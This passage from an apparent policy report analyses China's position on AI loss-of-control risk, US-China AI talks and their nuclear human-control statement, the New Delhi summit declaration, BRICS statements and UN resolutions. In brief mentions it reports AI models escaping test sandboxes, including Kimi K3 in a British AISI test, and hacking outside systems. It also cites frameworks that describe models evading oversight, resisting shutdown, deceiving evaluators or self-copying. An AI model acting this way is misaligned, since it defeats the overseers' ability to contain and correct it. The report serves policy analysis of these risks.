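China signed the summit statements at Bletchley and Paris but not at Seoul, and it endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration in 2026. The UN adopted China's resolution on capacity-building by consensus.

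China has accepted language about loss of control both before and after Seoul. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "issues of control", and within four months of Seoul its own standards committee published Framework 1.0, which puts the idea of AI evading human oversight more strongly. That idea is therefore unlikely to have been the obstacle at Seoul. The plan for thresholds is a better candidate, since China would have been agreeing to define dangerous capabilities in a process that Britain, Korea and their partners had started without it. China's exclusion from the leaders' meeting may also have mattered. Neither explanation has been officially confirmed.

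In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei sought Chinese cooperation on a slowdown but also wanted Washington to restrain China's AI capabilities, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Two days later, China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reported. China again stayed out in November, when six countries signed the Paris Call.

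Guo spoke on the day that TC260 published Framework 3.0. The timing was a coincidence, since the committee releases its framework every September during China's cybersecurity week and must have written most of it before Amodei's essay. The two positions are logically consistent, because a government can fear that AI will escape control and still refuse a remedy that would leave its country behind. The combination is still awkward, because the committee had just described several of the behaviours that were alarming people in California.

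### Development, sovereignty and export controls

Chinese officials explain their position with a few principles that have hardly changed since 2023. One is that development and security belong together. Chinese diplomats warned the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway horse" (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). Xi later used a similar image in Shanghai, calling AI a "fine steed" that should gallop with both speed and stability. On this view, safety means directing AI development, and slowing it is at best a last resort.

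The foreign ministry says China gives development and security equal weight, but Framework 3.0 makes innovation and development the "first priority" and describes risk prevention as its starting point and goal. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to security in both words and practice.

China's emphasis on sovereignty rules out a slowdown on American terms. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), called AI a "core sovereignty capability" and said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a bloc that includes China and Russia, likewise agreed to coordinate their AI rules and standards on the basis of "respecting national sovereignty", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council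 of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

China also wants the UN, where the United States cannot decide who takes part, to be the main channel for governing AI. Critics could fairly ask why it then founded a separate organisation, WAICO, with its headquarters in Shanghai. China answers that WAICO is open to all and supports the UN, and António Guterres lent that answer some support by attending the launch. He called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), though he also said that a handful of countries should not govern AI.

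The last principle is opposition to export controls and exclusive groups. Xi's 2023 Initiative already objected to both. In Shanghai he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", immediately after promising to keep AI under human control. Framework 3.0 even lists export controls among the safety risks of AI, on the grounds that some countries use them to cut off others' supply of chips, software and services. The Chinese word *anquan* naturally covers both a secure supply and a safe model, so this listing is less strange in Chinese than in English, where it looks like propaganda in a technical document. But because of it, a foreign government could not endorse the whole framework without also endorsing China's side of the trade dispute.

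### Concern, diplomacy or both

The argument that China's concern is sincere rests on the frameworks' domestic audience. Sheehan and Singer point out that TC260 released Framework 2.0 at a domestic event rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week, where China presented a vaguer plan for spreading the use of AI. Contributors included leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, and these organizations would have to apply the framework. The Communist Party also has a selfish reason to worry, because an AI that escapes human control would escape the Party's control too.

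Chinese specialists have also raised loss of control with Chinese readers. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology regarded the treatment of extreme risks, including AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour, as one of the most important changes in Framework 2.0. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025) uses a "Chernobyl accident" in AI as a metaphor and argues for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundant safeguards. Weng is a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, and a national research fund supported the work. This shows that the topic is respectable within official institutions, but it is weak evidence of what the leadership believes.

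The same documents can also be read as diplomatic positioning. TC260 wrote the first framework to carry out Xi's foreign-policy initiative, published official English versions, and has since added WAICO and export controls to the framework. Warnings about loss of control carry no downside for China as long as they lead to no binding limit, and they let Chinese diplomats present their country as the responsible power while Trump mocks the danger. Chinese officials are most specific when the dangerous models are American. The day before Framework 3.0 came out, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

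Geopolitechs suggests a more bureaucratic motive, that the Cyberspace Administration uses the annual updates to keep its influence over AI policy. If so, the frameworks would grow longer every year even if no one had become more worried.

Diplomacy alone is the least convincing of these explanations. A government that wanted only to impress foreigners would not need circuit breakers, a grading standard or a long appendix on agents. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) explains the whole pattern better, by arguing that Chinese policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable. Someone who believes this can take loss of control seriously, expect standards and monitoring to prevent it, and regard calls for a slowdown as either panic or a trick. The belief can be held in good faith, though it may be wrong, and the incidents in Framework 3.0 are evidence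 against it.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

More documents of the same kind will not settle how seriously China takes loss of control, because they would be expected under every interpretation of its position. Action that required China to give something up would be better evidence. China had labelling standards in force about a year after its first framework, and loss of control has had its own principle since September 2025. A binding standard that tested whether frontier models resist shutdown, deceive evaluators or copy themselves would be strong evidence of concern, especially if regulators could block a release. If China keeps issuing rules on content quickly but does not do the same for loss of control, that would suggest the warnings have low priority.

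In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox in which the British AI Security Institute was testing it. A Chinese regulator that took its own framework literally would want to know how this happened, and might make Moonshot fix the problem before its next release. If it acted publicly against a leading domestic developer, that would be hard to explain as diplomacy.

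China's conduct in WAICO could also help explain its refusal in Seoul, because it cannot object there to the guest list or to American leadership. WAICO's members could agree to report incidents in which AI systems act outside human control, or start work on shared tests. If China proposed either step, its refusal in Seoul would look like an objection to the venue. If WAICO instead spends its first years on training courses and industrial partnerships, China was probably objecting to the obligations themselves.

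Resentment of export controls is the hardest motive to isolate, because China can always cite the controls as a reason not to cooperate. Only a change in American policy would show how much they matter. If Washington relaxed its controls on chips and Beijing still refused common testing, the more likely reason would be sovereignty or the wish to catch up.

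## Talks between the United States and China on AI risk

The United States and China have also discussed AI directly since 2023. These talks have no host choosing the guests and no declaration for dozens of countries to sign, so two possible reasons for China's refusal in Seoul do not apply. The talks have produced little, and it is easy to overrate the results by treating a channel the two governments had only announced, or press reports of what officials hoped to agree on, as equivalent to wording that both governments published.

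### California and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. On AI, they agreed only that their officials should hold talks. They did not pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, although the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, had reported a few days earlier that they would.

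The White House said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. The Chinese foreign ministry listed a government dialogue on AI among more than twenty points of agreement and did not limit it to risk.

The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The United States called the discussion candid and constructive, and said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China also called it constructive, but said it had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. The two sides held no second round of talks while Biden was president.

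### The nuclear statement of November 2024

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese account made the same point. The leaders signed nothing, but because the two accounts match, this is the firmest agreement on AI that the two countries have reached.

Each side accepts that a person, not a machine, must decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, which rules out a system that would launch by itself on detecting an attack. This small commitment only affirms a need and has no legal force. Of the four questions, the statement comes closest to a yes on loss of control, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

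Both governments could accept the statement because neither had to change its plans. The United States had already adopted the same policy in its 2022 review of nuclear forces, and Britain and France had adopted it too. China's leaders keep tight central control of their nuclear weapons and promise never to use them first, so a machine with authority to launch would threaten their power. The statement also did not require China to discuss the size of its arsenal, which it avoids doing because the American arsenal is much larger. China had suspended arms control talks with Washington that July over weapons sales to Taiwan, so its agreement in November was not certain.

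The Lima statement does not define "control" or "decision". An AI system could analyse radar data, report incoming missiles, and recommend one of three responses to a president with six minutes to choose. The president would still make the decision, but it would be based almost entirely on the system's output. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he did not trust the new system. The statement would permit replacing such a system with a far more persuasive AI.

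Neither side can check the other's compliance. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but not the software in a command post. To prove that a person still decides whether to use nuclear weapons, a government would have to show its main adversary how its command system works, which would reveal where to attack it. Even if a government allowed an inspection, its engineers could change the software the next day, and the inspector could not tell whether an officer would overrule the machine in a crisis.

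### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Donald Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying they had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments. He mentioned AI's development and governance but gave no date or agenda. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the summit's new channels would achieve.

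By July the governments were preparing for talks in September. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, expected the talks to cover frontier models, theft of intellectual property and the risks of open-source AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials argued safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The prospect of revealing these also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say little.

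US and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's state visit to Washington, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. On 24 September, the day of the main talks, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

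China's account of that day makes Trump sound much keener than his own statement did, though he may well have said what it reports. In Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi proposes continuing the AI dialogue, preventing misuse together and keeping the technology under human control. Trump replies that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more.

The visit produced two results on AI, which both governments announced: a dialogue on its "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American wording comes from a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the Chinese version. The two match almost word for word, so officials probably negotiated the wording.

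The remaining differences between the two governments' accounts are mostly minor. The Americans promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November. The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but "AI" is the term used throughout China's list of outcomes, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). According to the same list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

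Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Washington might consider another incident like OpenAI's in July a domestic matter, but Beijing would surely want to hear about any model that hacks outside systems on its own.

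Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a teleprinter link created by a 1963 agreement that specified the equipment and the cable route. The United States and China have published no comparable details about the AI channel. As of 17 November, they had not said who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

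### Shenzhen and the weeks after it

Expectations rose before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. In October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) cited unnamed sources who described cooperation on AI as a possible result. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". This exchange would be the most useful item on the agenda for frontier safety, but Bessent described it as something he expected, not something the two sides had agreed to.

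On 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump used the trip to oppose global rules on AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

Back in Washington the next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up safety rules for AI together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not act autonomously in "major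 military actions".

The two halves of Bessent's statement set different standards. The first would require a person to take part whenever a ship's AI system decided to shoot down a drone, while the second would probably let the system fire by itself, because shooting down one drone would hardly count as a major action. Bessent did not say what counts as "major", and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

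China's account of the meeting mentions neither joint rules nor an agreement on military AI. Xi may well have agreed to both in conversation, since he often speaks of human control and had already accepted it for decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the evidence that he did is much weaker than the evidence for the Lima statement, which both governments published.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Kind of evidence |
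|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | Officials to hold talks | Channel announced by both |
| Geneva, May 2024 | One round of talks | Separate accounts, no joint text |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear use | Matching wording from both |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Dialogue between governments | Channel announced |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Nearly identical wording; channel announced |
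| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans in major military decisions; joint safety rules | American claims, absent from China's account |

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Neither China's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue, and there is no public sign that anyone has used the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

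### Why rivals might agree on narrow dangers

At the UN, Trump had rejected international control of AI three days before the White House announced the September results, and China had just dismissed the calls for a slowdown. Supporters of narrow agreements can explain why the two countries still agreed on something. An accidental nuclear launch would be as disastrous for the country that leads in AI as for the one behind it, so preventing it does not help either side win the race. A narrow agreement also avoids subjects on which neither will compromise, such as censorship and chips. Bessent made a version of this argument when he said that keeping a human involved had "nothing to do with competition".

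The Cold War offers some evidence that rivals can agree on ways to reduce the risk of conflict. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972, while backing opposite sides in Vietnam, they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. The Lima statement is harder to verify than those rules, because it concerns what happens inside a command post, where only one side is present, whereas both crews can see when one warship sails too close to another.

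The argument works best for a danger that neither government wants to use against the other, such as a nuclear launch by machine. All the advocates also list cyberattacks among the narrow risks, but both countries use cyber operations, and Bessent called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the talks. Shared testing of frontier models is difficult for a similar reason, because a test that finds a dangerous ability also reveals to a rival how far ahead a developer is.

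### The objection that such statements cost nothing

The nuclear statement committed the two countries to little, since it was close to a promise not to do something neither had ever intended to do. Neither is known to have cancelled a programme or disclosed anything because of it. It also did not keep the talks going, and the two countries did not agree to hold more until eighteen months later. A sceptic could add that its friendly language about human control makes the competition look safer than it is.

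The statement still showed that China was willing, at least in words, to match the American, British and French commitments. American officials had publicly urged it to do so in May 2024, and it did in Lima. A public commitment may also help officials in either country argue against automating too much of the command system. Both benefits are modest, and nobody outside the two governments can measure the second. But the governments gave up almost nothing to get them, so the objection is a stronger reason to expect little from such statements than to stop making them.

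CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts similarly saw no major breakthrough in the September summit but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The incident channel could eventually require more of both governments than the nuclear statement does. To use it, one government would have to admit to a dangerous failure, perhaps while its own experts were still trying to understand what had happened, and the other would have to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers.

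## The New Delhi summit and governments that put development first

Most governments have no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing. Many of them instead want AI diplomacy to bring them affordable access to the technology, people who know how to use it, and protection from the harm it already does. India built the fourth AI summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, around these aims. More countries endorsed its declaration than had endorsed any earlier summit text, and the declaration does not contain the word "risk".

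### India's aims

The New Delhi summit was the first in the series held in the Global South, roughly the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. According to CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), the aim was to amplify these countries' views and to act on both the opportunities and the risks of AI. But when the interviewer asked S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, whether the ministry was a regulator, an investor or a promoter, he said it saw itself "primarily as a promoter".

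Millennium Post's *AI must be human-centric in tech access, says IT Secretary Krishnan* reports that Krishnan's "key message" for the world was that AI must be human-centric and inclusive, with democratic access to AI resources. He gave his reason in a September 2025 speech, quoted by the Atlantic Council, in which he called the AI wave "probably the last opportunity" for the countries of the Global South, including India, to grow rich. If he is right, a Global South country that waits for AI to become safe may lose its last chance to grow rich, so caution looks much riskier to India's government than to Britain's.

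Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented a five-part vision under the acronym MANAV, a Hindi word for "human". PMINDIA's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists the parts as moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessibility and inclusion, and validity and legitimacy. Journeyline's *PM Modi pitches for democratisation of AI, presents MANAV vision* reports that Modi also said AI should have an open sky but that command must remain in human hands. This was a very general statement about control, and the declaration contains nothing like it.

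### The seven themes of the declaration

The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has seven themes, which India called chakras. Each theme has at least one voluntary initiative.

| Theme | Initiative | What the signatories do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Take note |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI | Take note |
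| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | Recognise its development |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Take note |
| Access for social empowerment | Platform for exchanging knowledge and practices | Take note |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development | Take note |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and a playbook on infrastructure | Recognise the principles, take note of the playbook |

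In diplomatic language, to "take note" of something is to acknowledge it without approving or joining it. The declaration also uses the word "voluntary" ten times. In the preamble, the signatories promise to work towards a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty", and the charter on access comes with a similar promise to respect national laws.

The section on secure and trusted AI describes security, trustworthiness and robustness as foundational to building trust and maximising AI's benefits. In other words, it values security mainly because people will not adopt systems they distrust. The signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. Their only statement on possible dangers is that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The working group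 for this theme was called Safe and Trusted AI, but the declaration's heading is "Secure and Trusted AI", and the word "safety" does not appear in the text.

The New Delhi declaration does not name catastrophic harm or loss of control. The Trusted AI Commons will include benchmarks, which could help a small country test a model. But everyone may adapt the benchmarks to their own context, so two governments could test the same model and get results that aren't comparable. The declaration links scientific institutions but does not back an international body, and unlike the Paris statement, it does not mention the UN's panel or dialogue.

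The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft that delegations received on 10 February. The draft matches the final text apart from small corrections, so nobody removed a warning about severe risks at the last minute. The declaration came out late on Saturday, 21 February, a day later than expected, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The delay probably had more to do with collecting endorsements than with the wording. But the 10 February draft was already a revision, and a government may have asked for a sentence on severe risks earlier and lost the argument.

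Critics found the summit declaration too generic to protect the public, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist who co-chaired the Safe and Trusted AI group and has since joined the UN's Scientific Panel, discussed the related complaint that India had left frontier risks behind in a Carnegie Endowment podcast that aimed to rebut it. The summit programme partly supports the rebuttal, since it included an official side event on the science of frontier AI safety and a session on international safety coordination. The Indian government's account of that session, Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026), said that frontier AI was advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern it. But governments did not endorse the programme, and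 the critics are right about the declaration they did endorse.

India had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, which described models that evade human oversight, but it left such language out when it hosted. The omission is decent evidence that India gives extreme risks a low priority, but not that it disbelieves in them.

### Counting the endorsements

News reports give different totals because countries kept joining and because reporters disagreed about whether to count organisations. The official list now has 92 entries, consisting of 90 countries, the EU, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. The earlier figures fit together once the late arrivals are in order:

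| Stage | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official count, 21 February | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| After Bangladesh joined | 87 | 2 | 89 |
| After Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, by 24 February | 89 | 2 | 91 |
| After Colombia joined | 90 | 2 | 92 |

The total of 91 comes from a ministry statement in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), which names Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala as the newest additions. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) has an earlier list of 89, which includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives "89 countries and the EU", which is the 91 without IFAD. The lowest figure, in the headline of The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi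 Declaration on AI* (2026), is probably a mistake, since the article itself gives 88.

Twenty-six of the 28 Bletchley countries endorsed the declaration, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel endorsed it too. Support was weakest in Africa, where only 12 of 54 countries endorsed a declaration meant to reflect the interests of the developing world. South Africa, Nigeria and the African Union did not endorse it, although they had signed in Paris. The Pioneer reports that about 118 countries took part in the summit, so more than two dozen attended without endorsing the declaration. They have not explained why, and slow paperwork is as likely a reason as disagreement.

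### Why the United States, China, Russia and Britain could all endorse it

The wording explains most of this, because it did not require any government to do anything it was not already willing to do. It also avoided what had annoyed Washington in Paris. The declaration does not use the words "multilateral", "inclusive" or "diversity", and it treats AI's use of energy and natural resources as a matter of efficiency. This meant leaving out India's own key words, "human-centric" and "inclusive". The American official Michael Kratsios was therefore able to endorse the declaration and reject global governance of AI in the same week.

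Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its stated reasons for not signing in Paris, which were that the statement was too vague on global governance and had too little on national security. The New Delhi text avoids the first problem by leaving global governance out. It has a section on security, but it never mentions national security, and its promise to keep studying "potential security aspects" does little to address Britain's second objection. This slightly strengthens the suspicion that Britain didn't sign in Paris partly because the United States didn't.

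China had a larger role in New Delhi than at the earlier summits that Britain helped to run. NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* noted that neither China nor the United States sent its head of state, and that the summit fell on the Lunar New Year, China's biggest holiday. But Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke in the plenary session. According to I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, he presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, promoted China's UN resolution on capacity-building, and acknowledged that AI brings risks countries must deal with together. The institute's vice dean, Liang Zheng, sat in the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency, joined several rounds of preparatory talks, and made recommendations on the summit's final documents. China had no such role in the testing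 arrangement at Bletchley or the leaders' declaration in Seoul. The New Delhi text also suited China's existing position on sovereignty, open-source AI and access.

Russia had not endorsed a text from any of the first three summits. The preamble's promise to respect national sovereignty would have appealed to Russia, which had already accepted much stronger language on the subject from BRICS.

### BRICS and the wider development-first position

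BRICS is a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Its leaders adopted a statement on the global governance of AI in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, and the partner countries Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba also endorsed it, as D'Auria reported for the group's Brazilian presidency. The statement is the fullest official account of the view that development should come first.

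The BRICS leaders put the UN at the core of AI governance and complain that the spread of other initiatives could worsen inequalities between countries. They claim that every country has a right to develop and use AI, to write its own rules, and to get access to the technology and its "critical components", which presumably include chips. The harms they list are mostly near-term: lost jobs, biased systems, fake images and video, misuse of cultural heritage, environmental damage, and students who rely too much on chatbots. They exclude military AI.

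On safety, they want countries to address "both immediate and long-term risks", each according to its own policies. Their examples of misuse are fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation, but not biological weapons. They insist that humans must keep "ultimate authority and oversight" but do not describe how humans might lose it.

The statement has a paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Its heading calls for a prudent approach, and in it the BRICS leaders warn that AGI in the hands of a few actors could deepen inequality and make other countries dependent on those actors. They do not warn about loss of control, which safety researchers would expect under such a heading. As with the Paris statement, the answers to the four questions are no on catastrophic harm, loss of control and common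 testing, and yes on an international body, since the leaders promise to help put the UN's dialogue and panel into operation.

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who hosted the meeting, was bluntest about concentration. D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* quotes his warning against AI as a tool of manipulation "in the hands of millionaires". The African Union made development the theme of its continental AI strategy of July 2024, whose subtitle refers to harnessing AI for "Africa's Development and Prosperity". The Group of 77, a UN bloc of more than 130 developing countries, had already rejected technological monopolies at a summit in Havana in September 2023, six weeks before Bletchley.

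The AI incidents of summer 2026 do not seem to have changed BRICS's position on AI much. In September 2025, its foreign ministers had called for AI governance under the UN with a real role for developing countries, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). A year later, its leaders met in New Delhi and recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth. This is the only passage on AI that Zhu (2026) reports in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*. In October, representatives of the members' parliaments backed equitable access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

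### Speculative risks, lower priorities and locked-in advantages

People who want development to come first can mean quite different things by it, and each version needs a different answer.

Some argue that catastrophic risks are speculative. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), a commentary on the New Delhi summit, welcomes a shift away from "theoretical hazards". BRICS, however, officially accepts that long-term risks need attention, and neither Chen nor Modi called them speculative. The officials who have come closest to doing so in public, Anne Bouverot of France on loss of control and Donald Trump on the existential threat, are from rich countries. The claim is also harder to defend now that models have escaped test environments and broken into outside systems. These incidents are far from catastrophic, but they mean the hazards are no longer only theoretical. Krishnan's forecast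 that AI is the last chance to grow rich is at least as speculative as the dangers.

A more careful version of the development-first position accepts the risks but gives them a lower priority. Suppose a health ministry can afford ten AI specialists. They could build a system that helps rural nurses detect tuberculosis, which might save lives within a year. Or they could test foreign models for their ability to design viruses. That would partly duplicate work in London and Washington, and the ministry could not stop a release even if the results were alarming. The first choice looks right even to someone who accepts that such viruses are possible.

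This reasoning is weak because a later danger can still need early work. Disease surveillance and cyber defence take years to build, and a government that waits for clear evidence of an engineered virus will build them too late. Governments also do not always have to choose, since a laboratory network that tracks tuberculosis could also help to detect a new pathogen. At the summit, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the nonprofit AI Safety Connect, refused to rank immediate and later dangers. In Voice&Data's *India summit shifts AI safety concerns from ethics to law*, he says India faces immediate harms such as misinformation and lost jobs at the same time as the risks of a race towards AGI.

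The last version holds that safety rules could lock in the advantage of countries and companies that are already ahead. The BRICS leaders say that standards must not become barriers to market entry for smaller companies and developing economies. The science academies of the BRICS countries complain in INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026) that AI capability remains concentrated in a few countries and firms. For example, a developer that trained its best models before a licensing rule took effect keeps them, while a newcomer must pay for audits and wait for approval. A cap on further development would have a stronger effect, because it would preserve the current ranking.

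This is the strongest of the three claims, because it does not depend on how likely a catastrophe is. Washington's June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models also showed that dependence has drawbacks. But the claim concerns how governments design rules, not whether they should have any. A testing requirement that applies only above a very high level of computing power falls first on American and Chinese companies and hardly affects a firm in Nairobi that adapts an open model for farmers. It would become a barrier only as computing got cheaper and newcomers reached the threshold, which is a reason to review the threshold regularly and give developing countries a vote on it.

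### The reply from exposure

The main reply to the development-first argument is that poorer countries have more to lose from a catastrophe and less to protect themselves with. This is clearest for an engineered pandemic, which would spread beyond the countries that build frontier models and do more harm in those with few intensive-care beds and no vaccine factory. By the end of 2021, a year after Britain began mass vaccination against Covid-19, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

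The argument is weaker for cyberattacks. Poorer countries often have fewer security staff and older software, but a hospital that still keeps paper records can keep working when its computers fail. Loss of control would endanger everyone, but governments differ in how much influence they have over the risk. A government with no frontier developer on its territory cannot order one to stop, and without its own evaluators it must rely on what foreign companies and institutes report about a model's capabilities.

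These countries' exposure is a reason to reject the claim that catastrophic risk can wait, at least for pandemics. It does not resolve the worry about locked-in advantages and may even reinforce it, because a country that fears an engineered virus has more reason to demand vaccines, defensive AI tools and early access to test results. The Bletchley testing arrangement included a plan to share such results with the countries where people would use a model. The New Delhi Declaration contains no request for this sharing, though it would be one of the cheapest forms of protection available to a government that cannot afford its own testing institute.

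## Votes and resolutions in the UN General Assembly

The UN General Assembly deals with civilian and military AI separately. Between March 2024 and August 2025 it adopted four texts on civilian AI by consensus, none of which mentions catastrophic harm. Its 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command does mention catastrophic harm, but it went to a vote and no nuclear-armed state supported it. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI in the general debate of September 2026, compared with five in the debate four years earlier.

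### Four texts adopted without a vote

| Text | Led by | Aim | Closest it comes to severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, 21 March 2024 | United States | Safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | Accidents and threats from malicious actors |
| Resolution 78/311, 1 July 2024 | China | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity | No severe risk named |
| Global Digital Compact, 22 September 2024 | Sweden and Zambia, as facilitators | Shared aims for digital technology, including a panel and a dialogue on AI | New risks for humanity, some not yet fully known |
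| Resolution 79/325, 26 August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain, as facilitators | Terms of reference for the panel and the dialogue | "Risks" as a subject for study |

The American resolution was the Assembly's first on AI, as China News Service reported in *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. It warns that badly designed or malicious AI could widen digital divides, entrench bias, weaken privacy, and add to the danger from accidents and malicious actors. The phrase about accidents and malicious actors could cover either an engineered virus or a phishing email. The resolution's firmest request is that states stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

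China's resolution calls on richer countries to share knowledge, infrastructure and training with poorer ones. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, a mild version of China's complaint about export controls. The United States and China each backed the other's resolution, which was easy because neither resolution limited what the two countries could build.

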